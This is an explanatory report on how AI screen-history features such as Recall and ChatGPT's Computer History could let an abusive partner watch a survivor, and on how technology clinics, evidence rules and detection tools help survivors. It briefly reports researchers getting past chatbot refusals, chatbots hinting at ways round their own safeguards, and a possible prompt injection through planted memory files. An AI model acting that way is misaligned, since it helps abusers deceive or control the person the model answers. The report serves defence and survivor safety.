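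Kaspersky cites the clear procedure for turning on Computer History as a difference from Recall. The user has to find the setting, read warnings, choose which apps and websites to include, and approve several permission prompts from the Mac. These steps inform the person who completes them, but a woman who receives the Mac afterwards will not have seen the warnings or prompts, just as the owner of a phone with stalkerware never saw the prompts that her partner answered.

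He would also have to sign the Mac in to a ChatGPT account with a Pro plan, so the gift would cost him at least $100 a month plus the price of the computer. She might notice the pause control in the menu bar, which Help Net Security mentions. But if she has never heard of Computer History, she may not know what the control is for, and on a new computer it would be among other unfamiliar icons.

Of the five routes, this one seems the least likely with current products. It would become easier if a cheaper plan included Computer History, or if a company included such a feature in the normal setup of a new computer, as Microsoft first intended with Recall.

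### A shared ChatGPT account

Computer History keeps its memory files on the Mac, so sharing a ChatGPT account doesn't automatically share the screen history. A partner who signs in to the same account on a phone shouldn't see the timeline.

Parts of the record can still leave the computer, because a summary that ChatGPT uses to answer a question becomes part of the conversation. OpenAI told Sataua, who was writing about the plugin for Apple Messages, that the desktop app stores conversations on the computer by default but that users can choose cloud storage. What a partner could find on his own phone may therefore depend on that setting.

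ChatGPT's memory of the account holder may also draw on conversations in the cloud. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other sources, including past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The memory doesn't retain every detail, so a partner who used this route would get fragments rather than the day-by-day record he could read on the Mac itself. Recall has no equivalent, since its snapshots stay on one PC.

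For most couples with a shared account, the chats would reveal more than any screen history. Chang and colleagues write that survivors now bring situations of coercive control to chatbots. *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support*, a white paper on chatbot design, reports that survivors often start with indirect questions. A woman may ask whether her partner's behaviour is normal, whether she is overreacting or how to avoid making him angry. If they share an account, he could read those questions even when he is away from home.

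OpenAI keeps adding sources that people can connect. In October 2026 it began letting users on every plan connect iCloud email and calendars, and free users in the United States connect bank accounts. Some American subscribers can also connect a credit report and receive alerts about changes such as a new account or a new address. If a woman had connected her credit report to an OpenAI account that her former partner could still open, he might learn from an alert that she had moved.

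Whether a woman would notice her partner using her account depends on how he got in. Since September 2026, OpenAI has listed recent sign-ins to an account with the time, location and device, although some details may be approximate or missing. If she had never shared her account, she could spot a phone she didn't recognise. If they both use the account, she would expect to see his phone in the list. He can read the same list, and it might show him roughly where she recently signed in. OpenAI's new locked chats open with an account PIN, so they offer her little protection if he knows it.

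### A question about last Tuesday

Suppose the woman in the earlier example looked up the shelter on Tuesday evening, and it is now Friday. She used the laptop for two hours that night and cleared the browser history afterwards. Her partner knows the password and PIN, and wants to find out what she did.

If the laptop has Recall, he signs in to Windows, opens Recall and enters the PIN again. Recall finds snapshots but doesn't summarize the evening. Two hours could produce up to 1,440 snapshots, which would take him 24 minutes to view at one second each. If he already suspects that she is planning to leave, he can search the snapshots for places to stay and may find the shelter's website at once. He would see the page as she saw it, perhaps with a telephone number and the list of things to bring.

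On a Mac with Computer History, he scrolls the timeline back to Tuesday, where about 12 entries cover the two hours. The raw events are gone by Friday, but the summaries remain. Kaspersky's sample diary has one-sentence entries, such as one about the user reading the news on two websites. A similar entry for Tuesday might record that the user read a women's shelter's packing list and then looked up bus times.

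He could also ask ChatGPT, since Computer History is designed to answer questions about earlier activity. Recall is most useful to him if he already has a suspicion to search for, but he can question Computer History without one and form one from the answers.

| | Recall | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| What he must get past | Windows sign-in, then a Windows Hello check | Mac sign-in, or nothing if the Mac is unlocked |
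| What he gets for Tuesday | Up to 1,440 images | About 12 written entries, or an answer to his question |
| What makes it quick | Knowing what to search for | Nothing more than the date |
| What he sees of the shelter's page | The page itself | A description of it |

The answer could also mislead him. The entries that Kaspersky and MacStories reproduce call the person at the computer "the user" or "User", which may mean anyone on a shared account. If the couple's teenage daughter had borrowed the laptop on Tuesday to read about shelters for a school project, the entry could look the same. A man who is already jealous is unlikely to ask her before drawing a conclusion.

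He could also make the opposite mistake, because Computer History can draw only on the activity it captured, as OpenAI points out. If the woman had used a private window or her phone, ChatGPT might report only that she looked at recipes that evening, and he might believe that was all she did. The missing activity would protect her this time, although the product wasn't designed to do so.

In this example, the assistant gave him something he couldn't have got from the browser history, her email or her phone's location. She had cleared the browser history, the one record she knew about, so he would have found it empty on Friday. He could have searched her email, but she hadn't written to the shelter, and her phone's location would have shown that she stayed at home. If she hadn't cleared the history, he could have found the same page there in a minute or two, and the assistant would have added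 almost nothing.

### Compared with stalkerware

The figures for stalkerware in this table come mostly from the 14 Android apps that Liu and colleagues examined.

| | Stalkerware on a phone | Recall | Computer History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 13 of the 14 apps hid or disguised their icon | Visible icon and settings | Visible in ChatGPT's settings and the Mac's menu bar |
| Remote viewing | Yes, on the vendor's website | Not built in, but possible with separate remote-access software | Not built in, though parts may reach other devices through chats |
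| Reach into the past | Mainly from the day the abuser installs it | From the day someone turns it on until storage fills up or a time limit passes | From the day someone turns it on until someone deletes the summaries |
| Ease of search | The customer reads through messages, calls and locations | Plain-language search that returns images | Plain-language questions that get written answers |
| Cost | Usually $30 to $100 a month | Nothing extra on a Copilot+ PC | From $100 a month for an individual |
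| Detection by security software | Uneven, with some popular scanners missing nearly half of samples | None expected, because it is part of Windows | None expected, because it is an ordinary feature of a known app |

Stalkerware is much better than a laptop's screen history for an abuser who lives elsewhere, because it allows remote viewing. The screen history also can't track where the victim goes when she is out.

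OpenAI has already built some of what someone would need to view the record remotely. Since May 2026, Codex users have been able to direct work on a Windows computer from the ChatGPT app on a phone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise en Edu* (2026). Computer History doesn't run on Windows, so this feature doesn't give anyone remote access to the record. If OpenAI extended the feature to Macs with Computer History turned on, anyone with access to the account could be in another city and ask what happened on the computer last Tuesday, and the most important difference in the table would largely disappear.

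Stalkerware mostly shows a man what happens after he becomes suspicious and installs it, although some apps can also read messages and call logs already on the phone. A screen history can show him more of what happened before. If his partner turned one on for work in March and he becomes suspicious in September, Computer History may hold six months of summaries from a time when neither of them was thinking about surveillance.

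Recall and Computer History each have a page in the settings, so someone who knows to look can find them easily. But no scanner is likely to alert the monitored partner to them, and she has no reason to see a work tool as a threat. A hidden app on a phone, by contrast, is obviously wrong once somebody finds it.

### Why the risk may be small

There are good reasons to think few abusers will use these recordings. The features are opt-in, and most household computers can't run them. They also record only computers, while much of a relationship's private business takes place on phones, so a woman who plans her departure entirely on her phone leaves no record of it in Recall.

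Abusers also have other methods that work. A man who can already get into his partner's phone and email would have to learn a new laptop feature, and it would show him less of her life.

Two security experts told Sataua how they viewed the Apple Messages plugin. Paul Walsh, a security and privacy specialist, warned that it could act like spyware. Dave Richardson, chief technology officer of the mobile security company Lookout, thought that word "a little too strong", because spyware takes information without permission and the plugin is off until a user explicitly grants access. He still saw a significant risk in turning it on.

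Richardson's distinction makes sense for a person who controls her own computer. It works less well in an abusive home, where the user who grants access may be the abuser or may be acting on his instructions. It also doesn't cover a woman who freely turned the feature on and whose partner later started reading the record. Opting in gives people valuable protection from surveillance they haven't heard of, but only while the person who opted in is the one reading the record.

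The sceptics are probably right that few survivors are affected in 2026. Very few can have one of these assistants, a partner who can open it, and something in it that he couldn't find more easily elsewhere. A woman who meets all three conditions is still at risk, and she is likely to have taken sensible precautions, such as clearing her browser history, and to believe that they worked.

### Experiments with chatbots

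The closest laboratory work is *AI-facilitated Coercive Control* (2026), by Haesoo Kim, Thomas Ristenpart and Nicola Dell, which appeared at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. The researchers imagined four scenarios in which an abuser uses conversational AI for coercive control, then tested how far Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT would comply.

*Anticipating and Responding to Emerging Forms of Technology-facilitated Gender-Based Violence* (Kim, 2026) outlines scenarios that included harassment and verbal abuse written by AI, and material for coercion or gaslighting (making someone doubt their own memory or judgement). They also included prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in the text an AI system reads so that it gives biased answers to another person.

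The tools refused direct requests for harmful content, but *AI Safety Interfaces for Domestic Violence Support* reports that the researchers could get past these refusals, for instance by leading a chatbot on gradually or changing its settings. Kim adds that the systems sometimes gave hints on how to get around their own safeguards, and that repeated exchanges could make the harm worse.

The researchers studied chatbots, not screen records. They made the requests themselves, so the results are evidence of what the products would do for an abuser, but not of how often abusers ask.

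The finding about refusals has little bearing on a partner who asks ChatGPT what happened on the computer last Tuesday. A chatbot can refuse to write a threatening message because the request itself looks harmful. The question about Tuesday looks harmless, and it is harmless when the computer's owner asks it. The partner has no safeguard to get past, so making ChatGPT better at refusing abusive requests would do little to prevent this use.

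Prompt injection may be more relevant. ChatGPT uses the memory files as context, and anyone logged in to the Mac account can change them. An abuser might be able to give ChatGPT false information about his partner's past activity and so change its answers to her. Nobody seems to have tested this in cases of partner abuse, and it would take more skill and interest than reading the files.

### No published cases

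There seems to be no published case of an abuser using Recall, Chronicle or Computer History to monitor a partner. Refuge and NNEDV, which both work on technology-facilitated abuse, don't appear to have reported one. Galperin's objection in 2024 and OSnews's warning were predictions, and Kaspersky's advice about relatives who are controlling is a precaution.

Published accounts of abuse mostly concern other technology, such as the trackers and wearables that Sugiura mentions. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, warns in *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* that abusers may use connected household devices to establish and maintain power over a partner. Both sources show that abusers use ordinary products, which makes misuse of a screen history plausible, but neither is evidence that it has happened.

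How much does the lack of cases tell us? A rough calculation suggests not much yet. Refuge's technology team received 967 referrals in the year to March 2026. Assume, generously, that every one of those survivors used a Windows 11 PC and that 10% of the PCs could run Recall. Assume also that one in ten people who could turn it on did so, and that one in five of their partners looked at it. The last two figures are guesses. The expected number of cases is then

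$$967 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \approx 2$$

Even if a fifth of the abusers who could use a partner's Recall record did so, one of the largest services in Britain would see only about two cases a year, so the lack of a published case would be unsurprising. If half of all Copilot+ PC owners had turned Recall on, the estimate would rise to about ten, and the lack of a published case would be slightly more reassuring. Microsoft hasn't published the share of owners who have turned it on.

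Someone would also have to recognise a case. jessmaeve writes that lawyers and police often dismissed the AI part of her account. A woman whose partner confronts her about the shelter knows only that he has found out. He could have seen it in Recall, read it in an email or watched over her shoulder, and he has no reason to tell her which. Unless the person helping her knows these features exist and checks the laptop for one, the case will probably be recorded as a guessed password or suspected spyware.

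## How technology clinics help survivors

At a technology clinic, trained volunteers or staff help a survivor work out how her abuser might be getting information about her and what she can safely do next. The best-documented clinic is in New York City. Havron, Freed and colleagues designed its consultations with the city's office on domestic violence and tried them out with survivors, as they describe in *Clinical Computer Security for Victims of Intimate Partner Violence* (2019).

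Survivors had few other places to go. The social workers, lawyers and police officers who helped them often felt they didn't know enough about technology. Staff at phone shops and computer repair services knew the technology but had no training in abuse, and could make matters worse by removing something without considering how the abuser would react. Over two months, the researchers refined their design in 14 focus groups with 56 professionals who work with survivors.

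### From referral to follow-up

A professional who already knows the survivor, such as a social worker or lawyer, refers her to the clinic. In New York, these professionals work at five Family Justice Centers, which also help survivors with legal problems, housing and counselling. The professional knows the history of the abuse and can help the survivor decide what to do about anything the clinic finds. The professional also passes messages between the survivor and the clinic's technologists, so in the original design the technologists never needed the survivor's name or phone number.

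The client brings her devices to a private room at the centre for a meeting that lasts 30 minutes to two hours. One consultant talks with her, another inspects the devices and, if possible, a third takes notes. The consultants first try to understand her situation, then investigate her devices and accounts, and then advise her.

Clinic consultants begin by asking the survivor what brought her in. As she talks, they check her account against a questionnaire and ask about anything she hasn't mentioned, such as whether her partner could know or guess her passwords, who owns her phone and pays for the plan, and whether the children take their devices when they visit him. The researchers added five questions about children's devices after professionals in the focus groups suggested the topic.

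Clients sometimes arrived with half a dozen devices, many accounts and a long history, so the researchers also created the "technograph", a hand-drawn map of people, devices and accounts with lines showing how they connect. It can reveal indirect routes into an account that are easy to miss in conversation. For example, a woman may have changed her password and turned on two-factor authentication, but her daughter's tablet can also receive the codes. If the girl takes the tablet to her father's house at weekends, he may still be able to get into her mother's account.

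The consultants then scan phones and tablets for dangerous apps and go through the settings of important accounts by hand. Google, Apple and Facebook, among others, show which devices have recently signed in to an account. The client and consultant read this list together, because only the client can recognize that a phone on it might be her ex-husband's.

In the last stage, the consultants explain to the client what they found and what she could do about it. They tell her what changing a password would achieve but don't tell her to do it. With her permission, they also explain the findings to the professional who referred her. Many clients leave without changing anything on their devices, because they need to plan first. If the consultants can't answer a question that day, they research it and send the answer through the professional.

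### The phone scanner

The scanner, called ISDi, runs on the consultant's computer. The consultant connects the client's phone or tablet by cable, and ISDi lists every installed app, including those hidden from the phone's menu. It doesn't read messages or photos. Half of the devices the researchers scanned had 170 or more apps, so ISDi adds up points for each app and puts the most suspicious ones at the top.

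| What ISDi detects | Points |
|---|---|
| The app is on a list of overt spyware | 1.0 |
| The app is on a list of dual-use apps | 0.8 |
| Someone installed it from outside the official store | 0.8 |
| Its name contains a word such as "spy" or "track" | 0.3 |
| It came with the phone | −0.1 |

Overt spyware from a vendor's website therefore scores at least 1.8. A family locator from the official store with "track" in its name scores 1.1, so it ranks lower but still well above an ordinary game, which scores 0. Havron and colleagues admit that the weights are somewhat arbitrary, but this mattered little in practice because ISDi never flagged more than five apps on one client's device. They chose to accept more false alarms to miss less spyware, because a consultant can quickly dismiss a harmless app.

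ISDi also checks whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, which would allow more powerful spyware. The researchers worried that spyware might alert the abuser to the scan, so they tested six products. Five gave the abuser no sign of the scan, and the sixth could show a technically skilled abuser that someone had connected the phone to another device, but not why.

### What the consultations found

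Over six months, the researchers saw 44 clients, 43 of them women, who brought 105 devices. They found at least one security problem for 23 clients, or 52%.

| Problem | Clients (of 44) |
|---|---|
| A password that the abuser knew or could guess | 14 |
| An unknown device, or the abuser's, with access to an account | 12 |
| A phone plan shared with the abuser or paid for by him | 4 |
| Possible spyware | 3 |
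| A device with its built-in restrictions removed | 1 |

The rows add up to 34 because some clients had several problems. Of the other 21 clients, 19 had no problem that the consultants could detect, and two described experiences that nobody could explain.

Most of these findings show only how an abuser could have gained access. If a woman's password is the name of a child she has with him, he could probably guess it, but he may never have tried. It is much stronger evidence if his phone appears on the list of devices signed in to her email.

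The scanner contributed less than the conversations and manual checks. It flagged 79 apps, of which 18 had nothing to do with abuse. The other 61 were dual-use apps, and clients recognised all but one, an app for watching a home remotely by camera.

Two of the three cases of possible spyware were on laptops, which ISDi can't scan. Consultants found them by checking each client's browser, which had an extension (a small add-on program) that she hadn't installed. One extension could read and change everything in the browser. The other monitored web pages, which would explain how the client's abuser knew what she was doing online.

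The low number for spyware may understate how often abusers use it, because almost all the clients had left the abuser and many had since replaced or reset their devices, which usually removes spyware.

In *Is my phone hacked?*, Freed, Havron and colleagues (2019) looked more closely at what clients feared. They analysed 33 consultations with 31 clients from the same project, so their figures overlap with those above. Eighteen clients had a general fear that the abuser was monitoring them, and 15 had noticed suspicious behaviour from a device, such as crackles or beeps during phone calls. Seven said that the abuser had "hacked" their accounts or devices. The consultants found security problems for 14 clients, most often a password that the abuser knew or could guess.

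Clinics often found a more ordinary explanation than the client expected. In an example based on several cases, a woman suspected spyware because her abuser kept getting back into her account after she changed the password. A scan found none. She had been saving each new password in a note or photo that her phone copied to a cloud account he could probably open.

Most clients were relieved when the consultants found nothing, but not all. One told them that finding nothing "doesn't make my experience any less real". She had a point, since a clean result can't rule out a method the consultants missed, or an abuser who follows her in the street.

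### Why removing surveillance can be dangerous

If a woman deletes stalkerware from her phone, her abuser stops receiving her messages and location. He may conclude that she has found the app or that someone is helping her. He could then confront her, look for another way to watch her or become violent to regain control. Changing a password carries the same risk.

Clinics combine technical advice with safety planning, in which they work out with a survivor how to act without provoking retaliation. A paralegal in one focus group could think of cases where leaving spyware on a device would help and others where it should be removed immediately.

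In the consultations that Freed and colleagues studied, safety planning typically covered three questions:

- What would the abuser learn from the change?
- What information would he lose?
- What would he be likely to do about it?

Suppose the woman at the shared laptop discovers that Computer History has been saving descriptions of what she does in the evenings. If she turns it off, the timeline will end that day, and her partner will see this when he next opens it. He will get no new descriptions of what she does, but he will still have the laptop, the password and every entry she hasn't deleted. Only she can judge how he would react. She might decide to leave the assistant on and look for housing on a computer at her advocate's office, so that the record at home continues as usual. He could still read about whatever she did on the laptop.

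A survivor who stops an AI assistant from recording a laptop's screen might have a little more time before her partner notices than one who removes stalkerware from her phone. A stalkerware customer may notice within hours that the website showing the phone's data has stopped updating, whereas a partner who relies on the assistant's recordings would normally have to go back to the laptop. If he checks it every night, she has less than a day.

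Even keeping a record of the surveillance can alert the abuser that a client has noticed it. One client found an unknown sign-in to her cloud account and immediately took a screenshot, which her phone would have copied to that same account. The consultants suggested deleting it. They also warned clients about taking printed advice home, especially clients who still lived with the abuser.

The client makes the final decision. One woman preferred to change everything at once rather than wait for her case worker, and to call the police if her abuser did anything. The consultants respected that. Another kept an account that her abuser could open through her child's tablet, because she would have lost hundreds of dollars' worth of music by starting a new one.

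Services differ in how readily they recommend disruptive changes. When one New York client was getting harassing calls from many numbers, the consultants suggested she consider changing her number. In an interview in *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls*, published by WAVE, a European network of women's organisations, a member of a specialist support team said the team doesn't tell survivors to change numbers, go offline or delete social media. It wants them to be able to use technology safely as they recover.

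The warnings about removal come from survivors and the professionals who support them. Neither of the 2019 studies measured how often cutting off an abuser's access leads to violence. Havron and colleagues kept in touch with the managers of the centres and heard of no client who had suffered retaliation because of a consultation. This is somewhat reassuring about consultations that include safety planning, but it is little evidence of how safe it is for a woman to delete an app on her own while living with her abuser.

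### Consultations by phone

The clinic had seen 144 clients in person by the time New York's Family Justice Centers closed in March 2020 because of COVID-19. It held its first remote consultation about two weeks after its last in-person one. *A Digital Safety Dilemma* (Tseng, Freed and colleagues, 2021) reports on 24 remote consultations with 23 women and on focus groups with seven consultants.

The dilemma in the title is that a woman may have to ask for help on the device her abuser is monitoring. Before each appointment, the clinic asked whether she had a safe place to talk and a safe device, meaning one the abuser had never handled. Some clients switched to another device, such as a work laptop. Others weren't sure their device was safe but chose to go ahead. The calls were audio only and nobody used names, so that an abuser listening in would learn as little as possible about the client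 or the consultants.

By phone, consultants couldn't connect a client's device to the scanner by cable, so clients had to read out the names of their apps. A team could check as many as seven devices in person but usually only one by phone. Consultants estimated that they spent another two or three hours writing advice after each call.

Even finding a menu could be difficult. In one call, a consultant who used a Mac tried to guide a client to the settings on her Windows laptop. The consultant couldn't see her screen, the client didn't recognise the button the consultant described, and the consultant had to look it up. Checking an unfamiliar AI feature this way would probably be at least as hard.

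Safety planning also became harder, because consultants could no longer walk down the hall to find a case worker. But some consultants thought clients learned more by doing every step themselves. Taking part from home may also have suited people who felt uneasy at the centres, where visitors typically pass through a metal detector staffed by police.

### Help that continues for months

A single appointment isn't enough when a survivor's risks can change afterward. She might turn on a screen-history assistant months later, or her abuser might learn her new PIN. From December 2020, the New York clinic assigned each client one consultant, whom she could contact again by phone, text or email. *Care Infrastructures for Digital Security in Intimate Partner Violence* (Tseng, Sabet and colleagues, 2022) describes the first eight months of this arrangement.

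Professionals referred 107 clients during this period. Consultants reached 72 of them, so about a third never got help from a consultant, partly because survivors who get harassing calls tend not to answer unknown numbers. Of the 72 clients reached, 62 agreed to take part in the research. Among these participants, 18 could safely use only phone or only email, and two could safely use neither.

Continuing contact with clients helped. Consultants timed calls for when an abuser was at work, and some clients disappeared for weeks, then got back in touch once they could communicate safely. Consultants could also see clients become more confident over several appointments.

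The work was harder on the clinic's volunteers, about 30 people who mostly had other jobs or were studying. They felt they should always be available, and some clients wanted emotional support that the volunteers weren't trained to give. The clinic's administrator pointed out that keeping one client for four months meant not helping ten others.

Consultants also struggled to know when a case was finished. They could find a suspicious sign-in, but they had no test to prove that nobody was watching. Some clients were still so alert to danger that a dropped call on a brand-new phone worried them. The consultants could explain that phones often drop calls and that an abuser who had never touched this one was very unlikely to have compromised it, but they couldn't promise that it was safe.

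### Few clinics and little evidence about outcomes

Most survivors can't get help from a technology clinic. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues report in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) that they know of only three such clinics in the United States, in New York, Seattle and Madison, Wisconsin. Many survivors turn instead to search engines and forums, and perhaps increasingly to chatbots. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) lists obstacles to expanding clinics, including the cost of training experts, the shortage of appointments and the distance from rural areas. Consultations also depend on what a distressed client can remember and feels safe saying.

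The Madison Tech Clinic is run by faculty and students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Working with 23 organisations across 17 counties, it has held 168 consultations since 2021, an average of fewer than one a week even if that period is only four years.

Several projects aim to extend the clinics' work. A speaker whose slides were published by the computing association USENIX (2023) called for a network of local clinics and presented a toolkit for starting one. Members of the Madison clinic have trained advocates to recognise technology-facilitated abuse, most recently at a workshop in End Domestic Abuse Wisconsin's *Staying Safer* (2026) series. Youssef, Cowan and Chatterjee (2026) helped design Sherloc, a tool for identifying and documenting abuse during clinic sessions. These projects could help clinics reach more people and keep better records, but the number of consultations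 doesn't show whether clients are safer a year later.

The New York studies don't show whether the clinic's help works, because they had no control group. If an abuser stops getting into a woman's email after her appointment, the clinic's advice may be the reason, or she may have moved out and bought a new phone. A trial that made some survivors wait for help would be hard to justify. Asking clients afterwards is difficult too. Few fill in surveys, and one consultant told Tseng and colleagues that clients always say thank you, whether or not the appointment helped.

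The samples are also small. If the 44 clients had been a random sample of survivors, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 38% to 66% for the share with a problem, and from about 2% to 18% for the share with possible spyware. But the clients came because they were worried about technology, and they were already getting help from a professional, so they weren't a random sample. The researchers also ran or volunteered at the service they studied, which the two later papers discuss.

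The studies give good evidence that consultants can find likely routes of surveillance that clients didn't know about. But only one of the 44 clients still lived with her abuser, so the studies show very little about how to help a woman whose partner uses the same laptop. This is their most serious gap for screen histories on shared computers.

### Would a clinic notice a desktop assistant?

The clinics' most specialised tools wouldn't find a screen-recording assistant on a laptop. ISDi works only on phones and tablets, and the Madison clinic also describes scanning iPhones, iPads and Android phones. Lists of recent sign-ins are useful for spotting an abuser's own phone or computer. But if he reads the assistant's history on his partner's laptop, there may be no new sign-in, and any entry on the list would show a device she recognises as hers.

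The questionnaire and the technograph are more promising because they would reveal that the couple shares a laptop, that he knows the PIN, and perhaps that he set up the laptop. A consultant would then have good reason to inspect it, even without having heard of Recall or Computer History. Consultants found the two browser extensions in much the same way, by looking.

A consultant may overlook a screen history because the client may have turned it on herself. Havron and colleagues distinguish between apps the client doesn't want, whose presence alone is a reason to talk about safety, and apps she does want, whose settings the consultant has to check. An assistant she uses for work belongs in the second group. She will say yes if the consultant asks whether she recognises it, so it would be more useful to ask who else can open it.

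The consultant also needs to have the computer in the room. Laptops made up only 12 of the 77 devices (16%) that clients brought to the consultations Freed and colleagues studied. On the referral forms from 2020 and 2021, laptops and desktops made up 40 of the 109 devices (37%) that clients listed as worrying them. The two groups of clients were different, but part of the gap may be because phones are easier to carry to an appointment. A woman also can't easily take the household's only laptop out for an afternoon if her partner would notice it was gone.

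Clinics could write guides to these assistants, as they have for Google and Apple accounts, but would have to keep them up to date. Volunteers who had written a guide to Chronicle in April 2026 would have had to start again in August.

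## Finding a screen history, keeping evidence and getting advice

A guide to one product may be out of date within months, but a trained helper could ask the same questions about any screen-history assistant: whether it is on, how far back its record goes, who can open it and where copies end up. A survivor needs the answers for safety planning because they indicate what an abuser may already know.

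### Checking the computer

| What the helper needs to know | Recall | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it is on | Recall's settings in each person's Windows account | ChatGPT's settings in each person's Mac account |
| How far back the record goes | The date of the oldest snapshot, although Windows may have deleted earlier ones | The date of the oldest summary, unless someone has deleted earlier ones |
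| Who can open it | Anyone who knows the PIN or has a face or fingerprint registered on the account | Anyone who can use the unlocked Mac account |
| Where copies may be | Normally only on that PC, though remote-access software could show it elsewhere | ChatGPT conversations that drew on a summary, which may appear on other devices |

A feature that is off today may have left a record from when it was on, as Chronicle may have done on some Macs. Recording must have begun by the date of the oldest entry. If that date is before the client turned the feature on, someone else may have turned it on earlier.

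Consultants at the Madison clinic already ask some relevant questions using Sherloc, a documentation tool they are piloting. They ask whether the client lives with the person she is worried about, and whether that person bought or set up any of her devices or has ever had physical access to them. If she answers yes to any of these, Sherloc adds a plain explanation of the risk to her printed report (Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Trauma-Informed Digital Evidence Collection*). Sherloc relies on ISDi, which can't scan laptops, but consultants can enter findings by hand. The clinic had used Sherloc in just three consultations when the paper came out.

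What the abuser knows can also be a clue. Prakash and colleagues explain that clinics treat unusually detailed knowledge of someone's phone activity as a possible sign of spyware. Similarly, if a man mentions a web page that his partner opened only on a laptop and told nobody about, a helper has good reason to check the laptop for a screen history as well as looking at the browser history.

The helper has to look by hand, because security software is unlikely to raise an alarm about a genuine feature.

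Checking the laptop may leave a trace. A visit to Computer History's settings could appear in its next summary, and a question to ChatGPT may stay in the client's chat history. So before either of them opens the laptop, she and the helper should discuss how her partner might react.

### Getting help from another device

Someone who thinks a partner may be reading her screen history should look for help on a device he can't reach. Otherwise, the assistant may record her search for a helpline. Prakash and colleagues suggest a computer in a public library, a prepaid phone the abuser doesn't know about, or a device on loan from a clinic.

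The accounts she uses there also matter, including any ChatGPT account she shares with her partner. If a shelter replies to her usual email address, its message could appear on the laptop's screen the next time she checks her mail. Restoring apps from a backup may also reinstall spyware on a new phone.

Some women can't get to a library or hide a second phone. They may find it easier to use a friend's phone or go to an advocate's office, particularly if they already have an ordinary reason to visit.

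### Deleting the record or keeping it

Deleting a screen history stops an abuser from reading it but may destroy evidence against him. WomensLaw, a US legal information site for survivors, defines digital evidence to cover any information on an electronic device that can help prove a case in court, so a saved snapshot could qualify.

If a man uses his partner's account while she is at work, Recall might save snapshots of him reading her email, writing to a friend in her name or shopping for a location tracker. It might not record him looking through the Recall history itself.

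Evidence of this kind is scarce. For *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025) held nine interviews and three focus groups with 19 people who help survivors with court cases, including advocates, lawyers, a judge and a police officer. They identified 25 difficulties with finding evidence and using it in court. Evidence of harassment came up in all 12 sessions, but evidence of spyware came up in only two. One participant had never seen a survivor with documents proving that an abuser had taken over her accounts. Another described a client who believed an ex had got into the client's computer and erased the traces.

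Survivors can often show only that an abuser was able to watch them, for instance with a screenshot that shows his phone in the list of devices connected to an account. Some have used evidence that he bought a tracker or searched for surveillance equipment. A screen history could record such a search, with the time and the words he typed.

A screen history would not necessarily show who typed the words it recorded. Participants said that abusers often deny sending a message or claim that someone hacked their account. A man who shares a Windows account with his partner could say that she made a search herself, and a Computer History summary that mentions only "the user" wouldn't contradict him. She would have a stronger case if her employer's records showed that she was at work at the time.

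The material may also disappear before a court hearing. In Wisconsin, the hearing for a full restraining order takes place about two weeks after a survivor files. By then, only Computer History's summaries would be left. The abuser's lawyer could easily challenge them because a model wrote them and anyone using the Mac account can edit them. Recall's encrypted snapshots would be harder to alter, but a partner with the PIN could delete them.

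Judges sometimes hold digital evidence to a higher standard because people can alter it. In one case, an abuser brought an edited printout of text messages to court. The survivor had the real messages, but the judge said he couldn't tell which version was true and denied the restraining order.

Too much evidence can also cause problems. One lawyer described clients sending hundreds of pages of texts, and another participant had heard judges say they had only 30 minutes for a case. Months of snapshots would be far more to review. Advocates help survivors choose the items that best fit the law, but each item still needs its date, time and context.

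Choosing what to submit is particularly difficult with a screen history because the history covers both people's activity. The snapshots just before and after the man's search for a tracker might show his partner's messages to a lawyer or the address of a flat she hopes to rent. If she includes them, he may see them, since evidence in a public hearing can reach the abuser. If she leaves them out, his lawyer can object that the context is missing.

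He could use the record against her too. In one Wisconsin case, an abuser showed the judge holiday photos in which the survivor looked happy, and the judge seemed moved by them. A man with access to his partner's screen history could similarly pick out affectionate messages or an evening of ordinary shopping.

If the record stays on the laptop, an abusive partner can keep reading it, delete it or make the survivor delete it. One participant knew of abusers who demanded a survivor's phone and removed things from it. Participants therefore recommended storing evidence in several places. However, a friend who keeps a copy may have to testify about it, and some organisations refuse to store evidence for clients.

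As a compromise, the survivor can work with a lawyer or advocate to copy the few entries that matter, store them where the abuser can't reach them, and then decide separately what to do with the rest. Even copying might alert him. Some survivors would rather delete everything because keeping a record of the abuse is too distressing, and the study treats that as a legitimate choice.

A clinic could help with the copying, although the Madison clinic has warned survivors not to rely on it to collect evidence. The clinic is trying to offer more with Sherloc, software that produces a report labeling each item as either captured by the software or entered by a person. These labels could make the findings easier to defend, but consultants who gather evidence may have to testify.

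The Wisconsin findings come from people who support survivors, not from survivors. Participants were mostly white women and worked mainly in the more urban counties. Procedures differ elsewhere, but proving who used a shared device is probably just as difficult.

### Detecting a partner's use of a phone

A screen history records what someone did but not who did it. Researchers have tried to record both with an experimental Android app called AID (Automated IPI Detection). IPI stands for "intimate partner infiltration", their term for someone close to a phone's owner getting into the phone and using it in ways that invade the owner's privacy. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* describes the app's design and first test.

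AID flags an event only if two conditions hold:

$$y = 1 \quad \text{if } u = 1 \text{ and } b = 1$$

Here *u* is 1 if the person using the phone doesn't seem to be its owner, and *b* is 1 if the activity is on a list of risky actions. Both conditions are necessary because a friend might borrow the phone to watch a video, and owners change their own passwords. The researchers drew up the list from 173 incidents in earlier studies. The list includes reading messages, deleting emails, changing account settings and installing software.

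AID recognises the owner from the phone's motion sensors and signals such as battery use and network traffic. It needs about five minutes of the owner's normal use to learn from. It then infers what someone is doing from which app is open and how they interact with the screen, without reading the screen's contents. The analysis runs on the phone at night, and the results go into a report for a trained professional. AID doesn't lock anyone out or send alerts, because either could provoke an abuser.

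The researchers tested AID with 27 people aged 19 to 30 from healthy close relationships. Participants carried out 44 tasks in six apps, including Gmail, Instagram and Amazon, on two models of phone.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Risky events that AID flagged (recall) | 93.6% |
| Flags that were correct (precision) | 92.1% |
| Harmless events that AID wrongly flagged | 7.0% |
| F1 score, which combines recall and precision | 0.928 |

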